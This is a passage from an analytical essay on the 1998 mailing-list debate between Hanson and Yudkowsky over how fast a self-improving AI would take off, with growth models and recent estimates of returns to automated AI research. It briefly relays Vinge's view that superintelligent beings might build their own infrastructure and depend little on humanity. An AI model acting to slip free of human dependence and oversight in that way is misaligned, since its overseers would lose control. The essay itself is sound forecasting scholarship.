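Now x can never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.1, the ceiling is 10 and the surge is modest. If r is 0.001, the ceiling is 1,000. With a time unit of twenty years, x then takes about 18 years to go from 1 to 10 and only about two more to go from 10 to 500. Anyone living through those two years would still see an explosion. Benford was right that resistance removes the mathematical singularity, but only strong resistance would rule out a fast transition, and he gave no reason to think it would be strong.

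### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

Damien Sullivan agreed with More that the old economy would still matter. In a post of 13 September 1998 titled *Singularity: been there, done that*, he also argued that the economy already was the superhuman intelligence people were waiting for. No one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies make them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind, but his decisions rest on more processing than any individual could do.

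Sullivan described Western civilisation as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and wishes through language, writing and prices. Large structures form in it when people need them and dissolve afterwards. One formed to fight the Second World War and another to send a few people to the Moon. He thought the great divide lay between societies that could organise themselves like this and those that could not. The societies that could owed their advantage to literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and trust. Outsiders could understand all this and still be unable to copy it, so the arrangement spread slowly. This example supports More's argument better than the computer does, because the knowledge is freely available and only the institutions are missing.

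Sullivan argued that linking people's brains directly would change "everything and not very much". For individuals, it would be a revolution that might abolish what it means to be human. Organisations would train people more cheaply, find exactly the thinker they needed, and perhaps suffer less from dishonesty, but they would still work much as they do now. Even if people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", an economist might record only a modest rise in national output.

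The comparison works for complexity but not for speed. A large firm can know far more than any of its employees, but it can't think faster than they can pass messages to one another. Vinge's case rested on machines that run much faster than brains. Sullivan's wartime example shows that a whole economy can reorganise under pressure, which makes decades of delay look less certain, but even then the change took years, not weeks.

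Hanson replied the next day that this was the right way to think, and used it to answer Finney, who had asked how he could judge an intelligence greater than his own. Hanson wrote that the market already does this, and that "smarter" creatures are the ones whose labour commands high pay. In these terms, Vinge's singularity is the claim that investment in better computer labour will earn enormous returns, and will keep earning them even when most of the economy is devoted to it.

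Hanson then said that to convince him, someone would have to start from the known history of returns on investment in computer hardware, software and human skills, identify exactly what would change, and show how that change would produce much faster growth. Nobody in the thread had done this. But pay is an odd measure of intelligence for minds that can be copied. In Hanson's own account of uploads, a brilliant contract lawyer's wage falls as her copies multiply, although none of them becomes less clever.

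### Could superhuman minds do without everyone else?

Benford and More both assumed that the new minds would need existing human society. Benford argued that even a group that had advanced beyond human view would have to protect its physical necessities from "outraged humanity" and deal with everyone else to command physical power. Vinge disagreed with Benford only on this point. He thought it plausible that the transcendent beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind. He added that some barriers people consider immovable might be misconceptions.

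Vinge did not explain how they would build it, but Yudkowsky did, with what he called rapid infrastructure. He expected that an AI would not stop improving before it could design molecular manufacturing, which would replace the slow factories and suppliers More described. If he was right, the six years of physical work in the research example would shrink along with the four years of thought. But the AI would have to use existing factories and suppliers to develop the new manufacturing, so some of More's delay would remain at the beginning.

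Nick Bostrom's symposium comment considered the effects of nanotechnology and superintelligence separately. With nanotechnology but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because complicated machines are so hard to design. Presumably, it would take several years before most products came from nanotechnology. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include experience and thought. So More's physical limits might still apply to building bridges and growing crops while intellectual life changed quickly.

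### What present AI systems can show

More returned to the subject in 2025 in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, where he published *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. By then researchers could watch a powerful new kind of software spread through the economy and compare what it could do with what firms gained from it.

Output could grow much more slowly than ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI lets programmers write code three times as fast, but coding was only a third of the work of releasing a program. If the rest takes as long as before, a company releases about 29 percent more programs. Even instant coding would raise the number by only 50 percent. Sales might rise by less still, because users have only so much time for new programs.

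A gap of that kind would support the mechanism that More described, but it would be much weaker evidence for his conclusion, which concerned minds better than human ones. As long as people decide what to build, check the work and persuade customers to buy it, they set the pace. A superintelligence could do many of those jobs itself, and the two thirds of the work that had not sped up would begin to shrink too. Believers in a hard takeoff expected the jump only after machines had passed the human level, so slow gains before then don't count against their view.

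Existing firms also have to fit AI into the way they already work. The productivity lag More described came from that kind of refitting. A superintelligence could start its own companies, which would have no old processes to redesign but would still need premises, machinery, permits and customers.

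## Does each gain in intelligence make the next one easier?

Buildings, machinery and permits would slow a superintelligent company more than a program redesigning itself. How fast the program improves depends mainly on whether each improvement helps it find the next one sooner. Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* assumes that each one does, in a passage he called "Recursive Moore's Law". The passage gives the reasoning behind the series of shrinking intervals he had posted to the list in 1996.

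Once machines do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time to the next, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. The essay puts the start of this process around 2035, when computers would reach human ability if people keep doubling performance about every two years. A shorter version of the passage, quoted in the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, gives the date as 2021.

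Yudkowsky called the estimate pessimistic because it includes faster thinking but not better thinking. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

### The exchange of 18 September 1998

On 18 September Hanson told the list that this was the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he could not tell what determined the doubling time. If it was the amount of thinking done by all of humanity, he argued, the history did not fit. Computers had not improved at all for most of the time that the population was growing, and they had not begun to improve three times as fast when the population tripled after 1930.

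The doubling time might instead depend on the thinking done in hardware research. Hanson objected that the doubling time should then have shortened in proportion to the growing number of researchers in the industry over half a century. He believed it had not, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling.

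The last objection is the weakest, because Yudkowsky's machines are faster as well as more numerous. A person who thinks twenty times as fast can finish a series of steps that each depend on the last in a twentieth of the time, if every step consists of thought, while twenty people at normal speed can't. The historical objection is harder to answer, because research effort had grown and progress had not sped up to match, so something must have offset the extra effort.

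Damien Sullivan replied within two hours. Like Finney in 1996, he objected that engineers already used computers to design computers, so the essay was wrong to credit past progress to "constant, unenhanced minds". In his crude model of invention, a mind thinks up possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. People already used paper for much of the remembering and computers for much of the evaluating, so the next step was for computers to think up the possibilities too. He saw no reason why this would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

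Suppose a chip generation takes one year of human thought and one year of calculation, and each new generation of chips halves the calculating time. The generations take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one. Progress speeds up for a while and then settles into exponential growth. Once machines do the thinking as well, no part of the cycle has a fixed length, and the intervals can shrink towards zero. Sullivan's loop could therefore become explosive at this step, which he considered obvious, as long as the work doesn't get harder as fast as the machines get better.

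Yudkowsky answered about an hour after Sullivan that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He said nothing justified continuing the old doubling time forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still thought the passage showed that once technology can improve intelligence, "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve". He wrote that anyone who studied positive feedback would say that it speeds things up vastly and pushes them to extremes. But a savings account also has positive feedback, since interest earns interest, and at a fixed interest rate it grows by the same percentage every year.

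### When each doubling is harder than the last

Ten days earlier, on 8 September, Hanson had written that smarter creatures are better at making any particular improvement, but that they try the easy, valuable ones first. The remaining improvements are harder, and this growing difficulty works against the creatures' growing ability. He granted that an AI could modify its own mind more easily than people can. But people had also been accumulating easier ways to modify their society and themselves, and he asked why a seed AI should find a "very long stream" of easy improvements when nobody else had.

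His objection can be included in Yudkowsky's series. If each doubling of speed requires *d* times as much work as the one before, each interval is *d*/2 times as long as the last, because the researchers work twice as fast after each doubling. If the first doubling takes two years and *d* is below 2, the intervals add up to 2/(1 − *d*/2) years.

| Work per doubling, relative to the one before (*d*) | Successive intervals in years | Time for ten doublings | Long run |
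|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, … | 4 years | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, … | 7.5 years | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, … | 16 years | Infinite after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, … | 20 years | Exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 227 years | Ever slower growth |

In Yudkowsky's passage, *d* = 1, so the thousandth improvement is no harder than the first. Rising difficulty doesn't by itself refute him, since the series still explodes at *d* = 1.5. But the difference between an explosion at *d* = 1.9 and ordinary exponential growth at *d* = 2 hardly matters for the first decade or more.

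Two decades later, Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists produced the figures Hanson had asked for. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and they found the same pattern elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research.

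This confirms Hanson's suspicion, but the size of the effect favours Yudkowsky. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the roughly four decades the estimate covers. An 18-fold rise spread over 21 doublings makes each one about 15 percent harder than the last, so *d* is about 1.15. With that value, the intervals in Yudkowsky's series add up to 4.7 years instead of 4. The difficulty grew far too slowly to stop a runaway among researchers whose speed doubles each time.

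The calculation assumes that machines do all the research and that its speed depends only on how fast they think. Chip designers also need factories and test runs, which is why Max More expected physical work to limit the speed of progress. Yudkowsky's seed AI would avoid most of this work by improving only its software, so the more important question is how quickly software gets harder to improve.

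### Power, optimisation and intelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up that question in private. On 24 September Yudkowsky explained once more that a seed AI's path depends on its computing power, the optimisation of its code and its intelligence. Hanson had translated this into equations. Write P, O and I for the three quantities, and P′, O′ and I′ for their rates of change. If the AI spends fractions *a*, *b* and *c* of its time on improving each, then

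P′ = a·A(P, O, I)

O′ = b·B(P, O, I)

I′ = c·C(P, O, I).

The functions A, B and C describe how quickly an AI with given resources can improve its hardware, its code and its intelligence. If all three reach zero, progress stops.

Yudkowsky replied "Exactly", with one reservation. He thought an AI's ability limits how good a design it can produce, not how quickly it improves on existing ones. A stupid AI might design a chip, but the chip would be slow and crude, and useless to anyone who already had better ones. He then simplified the problem by holding the hardware constant, as in his earlier account. The AI would alternate between raising its intelligence and optimising its code, switching each time it got stuck.

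His reservation deserves more attention than either man gave it. If an AI's ability limits which improvements it can make, it will quickly make all of those and then stop until something increases its ability. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) develops a similar idea, comparing an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will clear them fast, but adding more such robots won't get the apples at the top picked.

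A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible offers some evidence. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and AI agents had contributed only a little. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain, mostly on ideas that failed, though it called the figure very uncertain. METR also had six AI models attempt the task. This was a hard test because they started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, which left few easy gains.

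### "Either flat or sharp"

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had only listed a breakthrough as one of many logical possibilities. Yudkowsky answered by combining optimisation and intelligence into a single quantity *y* whose rate of improvement depends on its own level, y′ = f(y). He claimed that for any reasonable function *f*, the solution is a curve that is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either peter out or sustain themselves.

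The simplest family of such functions is the one in Moravec's later equations, with a constant added:

y′ = c·y^k, with y = 1 at the start.

Here *c* sets the initial speed, and *k* determines how strongly past gains help with new ones. If *k* differs from 1, the solution is

y = (1 − (k − 1)·c·t)^(−1/(k − 1)).

As in Moravec's version, *y* becomes infinite in finite time when *k* is above 1 and grows exponentially when *k* is 1. When *k* is below 1, *y* keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. The table sets *c* so that *y* would double every two years at its initial growth rate.

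| *k* | Time for a thousandfold gain | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 177 years | Growth rate falls towards zero |
| 0.9 | 29 years | Growth rate falls towards zero |
| 1 | 20 years | Growth rate stays constant |
| 1.1 | 14 years | Infinite after 29 years |
| 1.5 | 5.6 years | Infinite after 5.8 years |

So Yudkowsky was right that *k* = 1 divides two kinds of growth and that an exact balance is unlikely to last, but he was wrong to conclude that only flat and sharp curves remain. A program with *k* = 0.9 and another with *k* = 1.1 reach a thousandfold gain 15 years apart, and an observer would struggle to tell them apart in the first few years. Even with *k* = 0.5, the program keeps improving forever, though by a smaller percentage each year.

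Yudkowsky's next sentences contain a counterexample. With constant intelligence, he wrote, technology follows t′ = t, "the exponential growth we all know and love", which is neither flat nor sharp. He then supposed that technology also raises intelligence and that intelligence sets the growth rate, and concluded that t′ = e^t was more realistic. This equation becomes infinite in finite time, but it doesn't follow from his premises. If the growth rate is proportional to intelligence, and intelligence equals technology, the equation is t′ = t·t = t², which also becomes infinite in finite time, though it takes longer.

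Both equations leave out Hanson's point about easy improvements. If progress gets harder in proportion to technology, the added difficulty cancels one factor of *t*, the equation becomes t′ = t again, and the explosion disappears even though the feedback is as strong as before. Yudkowsky published a paper on the returns on improvements in 2013, but in 1998 neither he nor Hanson had any measurements of them for AI research.

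### Estimates for AI research

Economists now write the same equation with the exponent taken apart. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1 − β).

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the amount of research done in parallel less than doubles the progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

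Suppose AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and better technology raises their output in proportion to A^η. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λη − β), which is Yudkowsky's equation with k = 1 + λη − β. The growth rate rises if the ratio r = λη/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the return to research effort, is the number of times the AIs' research capacity doubles when total past research doubles. In the doubling series, r equals 1/log₂ d, so a return of 1 means each doubling takes exactly twice the work of the last.

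Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Some of the paper's authors work at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. In the terms of the earlier table, these estimates put *d* between about 1.8 and 1.4. If the returns stayed at these levels after complete automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

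Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas. Chan and colleagues write that, based on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if these experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider it unclear whether the experiments must grow that much, since researchers can already learn something about large systems from small ones.

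Tadepalli also rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He gives the example that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research AIs get out of a unit of computing power on tasks they can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks they can do at all.

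In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion can't continue for long unless both efficiency and capability improve. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't yet do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. In the long run, the slower kind of progress sets the pace. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a similar scheme, in which power stays constant while the AI improves its code and its intelligence. Yudkowsky had the AI work on whichever of the two was not stuck, but by Tadepalli's argument the explosion would soon end if either stayed stuck.

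Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The second figure is barely above the threshold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he let all the inputs vary within their uncertainty, 49 percent of the simulations produced an explosion. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

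The model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would stop them. For that reason, its result isn't a forecast that an explosion is as likely as not. The rate of efficiency progress matters most in the model. Learning that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

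### The length of a cycle

Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates, but they don't say whether the acceleration takes days or decades. That depends largely on how long an improvement takes to produce a better researcher. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic, as

R = χ·a/σ.

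Here *a* is how much a gain in AI ability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The rate of amplification can't exceed ln R/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle, however much effort goes into the research.

If R = 1.5, an extra gain doubles at most once every 1.7 cycles. That is about once every five months if developers must train a new model each time and training takes three months, but about once every five hours if the program can rewrite and restart itself in three hours. Two people could therefore agree about returns and still disagree about whether to expect a hard or a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump within hours depends on short cycles as much as on high returns.

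Today's AI systems don't improve the way Yudkowsky imagined, by rewriting a program of moderate size. A large training run currently takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can improve a model faster by repeatedly adjusting one they have already trained, but nobody knows how much improvement that method can produce.

Burtsev also warns against judging R from the speed of progress alone. A developer who buys more computers can make rapid progress with R below 1, while amplification with R just above 1 may start too slowly for anyone to notice. R can also fall below 1 again as the remaining improvements get harder, which ends the acceleration until a new method makes more improvements possible.

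Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. If software already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. A spurt can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work, and the rest then limits overall progress.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI developers have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from early chatbots, which wrote short pieces of code for people to copy into their programs, to agents that write and edit entire files. In September 2026, the company announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person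 supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas the company measured.

The share of work that an AI leads does not measure speed. If Claude's 26 percent had taken no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, the research would have gone about 35 percent faster. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people still spend time on supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring an AI's share of the work, and that using AI to rate work done by AI carries risks.

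OpenAI has published a chart, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces, showing that its median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers would hardly use so much AI if it didn't help them. But spending is an input to research, and if research effort rises sharply while progress continues at its old pace, the returns to effort have fallen.

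Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test by multiplying three quantities: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from a gain in AI ability, and the gain in ability that comes from better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

They set the first quantity to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A 2.7-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms adds about 6.5 points on this index. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means that each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

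The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 percent per point. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains.

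But the effect of the latest points may differ greatly from the average over all 16. If the first eight had each raised productivity by 3 percent, the last eight would have had to raise it by about 15 percent each to produce the same fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been increasing. Two of them wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that their calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

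The threshold is no firmer than the comparison. It depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper lists several estimates besides the one it uses. Putting them into the same formula gives these results:

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | Return to research effort | Extra research effort required per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
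| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9 percent from the engineers' survey would already exceed the threshold under the highest estimate, but not under the others. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process.

Measuring the return to research effort, with the number of people and computers held constant, would settle the question. The return is above 1 if doubling all past research more than doubles the research that AIs can do on the same computers. Each gain then brings the next one sooner, for as long as the return stays above 1 and people are not needed for the remaining tasks. A return reliably above 1 would support Yudkowsky on this point, and one reliably below 1 would support Hanson. To measure it, researchers need to know how much computing power AI developers have used to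 train their models since 2024 and how those developers divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, but the companies have published little of this.

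## Few large insights or many small ones, and what past growth can show

Nobody in 1998 had measured the returns to AI research, so Hanson and Yudkowsky argued from the history of the field. If most progress comes from a few large insights, a program that finds the next one could jump far ahead, but if it comes from thousands of small ones, the program has to work through them and its progress will look more like ordinary growth. On 11 September Yudkowsky gave "no big wins in intelligence" as an example of a flaw that would probably count against any version of the singularity.

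### Five breakthroughs on one page

On 8 September Hanson wrote that easy, large improvements are very rare and that growth comes mainly from accumulating small ones. He thought people who wrote AI programs had learned the same lesson. Yudkowsky replied an hour later that the history of AI looked to him like "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and named five of the wins.

Two days later Hanson proposed a test. If half a dozen insights made up most of the field, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he concluded that the many small insights people pick up over years of reading and experience must be important. That evening Yudkowsky wrote the page, with one sentence for each breakthrough.

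| Breakthrough | What it was | The insight, paraphrased from Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| HEARSAY II | A program for understanding speech | Use many small procedures that share data, not a hierarchy of procedures |
| Marr's theory of vision | An account of how a mind gets from an image to objects | Extract simple features first and build complex ones from them |
| Neural networks | Programs made of many simple connected units | Let small trainable elements catch a pattern instead of programming it |
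| Copycat | A program that solved analogy puzzles | An analogy consists of smaller matches that have to fit together |
| EURISKO | A program that revised its own rules of thumb | Rules of thumb that work on any subject also work on rules of thumb |

He compared these sentences to general relativity. Its central idea, that gravity is a curvature of space-time, fits into two sentences, but understanding it takes years. He called it one large, complex insight within the larger structure of science, which also contains many small ones.

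This is a fair defence of large insights, but much of Hanson's point still holds, because a reader of the page would lack the years of small ones. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on which kind is still missing near the end. A program that lacks only one large idea could jump when it finds it, while one that has the large idea but lacks the small pieces still has a lot of work to do. Yudkowsky expected years of adding computers and adjusting code, then a breakthrough in architecture, so he assumed a large idea would come last.

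In the same message he cited a new model of evolution by the biologist Orr. In this model, adaptation needs only a few major mutations, and the number of mutations rises exponentially as their effects get smaller. Yudkowsky presented this as evidence for large steps, but it's compatible with both views. Most of the mutations are small, but a few large ones may account for much of the total effect. Neither man said whether he was counting insights or adding up their effects.

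John Clark, another member of the list, thought Hanson's argument was good but asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights and the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson answered that he would need an analysis of why the rate would rise so much. He accepted that an AI able to pass on its own changes might develop faster, all else equal, but they were arguing about how much faster.

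### EURISKO and Cyc

EURISKO mattered to both sides because it was the closest anyone had come to building a seed AI. Douglas Lenat started work on it in 1976, and some of its rules of thumb were for changing the others. It won tournaments with tactics no human player had thought of using. But like its predecessor, a program that looked for mathematical concepts, it stopped making much progress once it had exhausted the rules and knowledge it started with.

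Lenat concluded that a program needs a large store of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much by itself. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people entered that knowledge by hand as logical statements. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table (Lenat 1995). Hardly anyone publishes such facts, because writers assume their readers know them.

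Hanson thought Yudkowsky had ignored what Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, learned from it. As Hanson read him, Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He wrote that Cyc had failed all its major goals, and that common-sense knowledge might be important but couldn't be captured by a semantic net (a web of labelled links between concepts). He argued that Lenat had succeeded with one large insight and failed with a lot of smaller ones.

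Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use after 31 years. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) put its final size at about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and concluded that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Marcus was kinder in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calling Cyc awesome in scope but unwieldy in implementation. Hanson remained sympathetic to the project, and his contributions to the 2008 debate published by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues include one titled "I Heart Cyc".

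Despite Cyc's failure, Lenat was right that a capable program needs an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge. His mistake was having people type them in. Today's language models also depend on such knowledge, but they acquire it by training on text. The method that worked was the third item on Yudkowsky's page. In September 2026 a neural network, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

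But the insight took a long time to produce results. *AI Generations* (2025), a history of the field, notes that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, could not have succeeded without decades of earlier work on algorithms. Someone who read Yudkowsky's sentence about neural networks in 1998 would have known to work on them, but not how to get them to succeed.

### Where the gains in language models came from

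Long records from other parts of computing seem to favour Hanson. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over the years. Grace warned that the figures relied heavily on judgment and probably overstated typical progress.

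But a smooth curve doesn't prove that progress came from many small insights, as later work on language models shows. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. One well-known estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced it.

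They first trained small models and removed or replaced one component at a time. Most of the changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two complete designs at different scales. The older LSTM processes a text one word at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, and the gap widened as training runs got larger. They extrapolated this gap to the training budgets of 2023 and added the gain from a 2022 discovery, which also grows with scale. Developers had been training models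 that were too large on too little text, and they learned to balance the two.

Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by doublings.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Smaller refinements | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
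| All together | about 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of this total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. This pattern closely resembles the "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" that Yudkowsky saw in the field's history.

The Transformer resembles Yudkowsky's sudden jump less closely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the training budgets of 2017. The rest of its advantage appeared over several years, as developers paid for larger training runs. If they had kept one modern design since 2017 and only made the models bigger, efficiency measured against the LSTM would have appeared to rise by about 63 percent a year without any new invention. Part of the gain in language models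 therefore fits an exception that Yudkowsky allowed for in 1998. He wrote that a field sometimes improves slowly because its principles are right but computing power is short, and gave voice recognition as an example.

Dependence on scale can also limit a program that tries to improve itself on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to exploit them. Automated researchers could then suddenly make algorithms much better, but AI ability would rise only as developers acquired more computers. A program might also overlook its best idea, because an idea that works well at a large scale can look unimpressive at a small one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the best advances needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate.

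An amount of computation that was large in 2017 is small now. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates the computation behind the Transformer at about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.3% of the 1.3 × 10²² operations that Gundlach and colleagues use as a 2023 training budget. A program with modern hardware could therefore run many experiments of that size, but it would still need larger runs to find out how valuable each result was.

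Cunningham and colleagues write that the evidence for scale dependence is conclusive, which is too strong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 rests on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. It adds that better data more easily explains why AI systems have recently improved without much growth in training computation. The total is also uncertain. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930-fold, about twice the later figure, though the share of the scale-dependent changes was close to 90 percent in both. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the later total.

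### The contribution of better data

Some of the missing factor may come from better training data. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers hardly changed their core training methods between 2022 and 2024, but used more and better data and built larger models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. Over that period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so developers could benefit from better text without the newest recipe.

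This supports Hanson, and to some extent Lenat, because curating text consists of many small decisions about what to extract, filter out and keep. But the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest single advance, the Transformer itself. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that most of the collections were selected from the same finite scrape of the web.

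The two studies are more compatible than their headlines suggest. A large insight came first, and developers then improved training through many smaller changes. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example of the second stage. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold fall. Several improvements combined to produce it, none of which would count as a breakthrough alone. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and better use of the hardware 2.5.

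Clark's question has since become more practical. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like work an automated researcher could do, since it can train a model on each version of the data and compare the results. If so, a field that advances by small steps could still advance quickly once machines do the research. Its speed would be limited by how many training runs they could carry out.

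### Is past growth evidence at all?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether any of this history was relevant to a self-improving program. On 7 September Yudkowsky had dismissed the comparison between human brains and a seed AI, writing, "You can't draw conclusions from one system to the other."

On 17 September Hanson asked Yudkowsky which analogies he would accept, if any. Hanson suggested the evolution of the biosphere, world economic growth, human and animal learning, the adaptation of corporations, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, science, AI research, computer hardware and particular learning programs. "None, of course", Yudkowsky replied. He said he had written a design for the AI, so he didn't need to reason from analogies. He applied the same rule to his own side, calling the argument from Moore's law specious unless a computing researcher could explain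 how to reach the next level.

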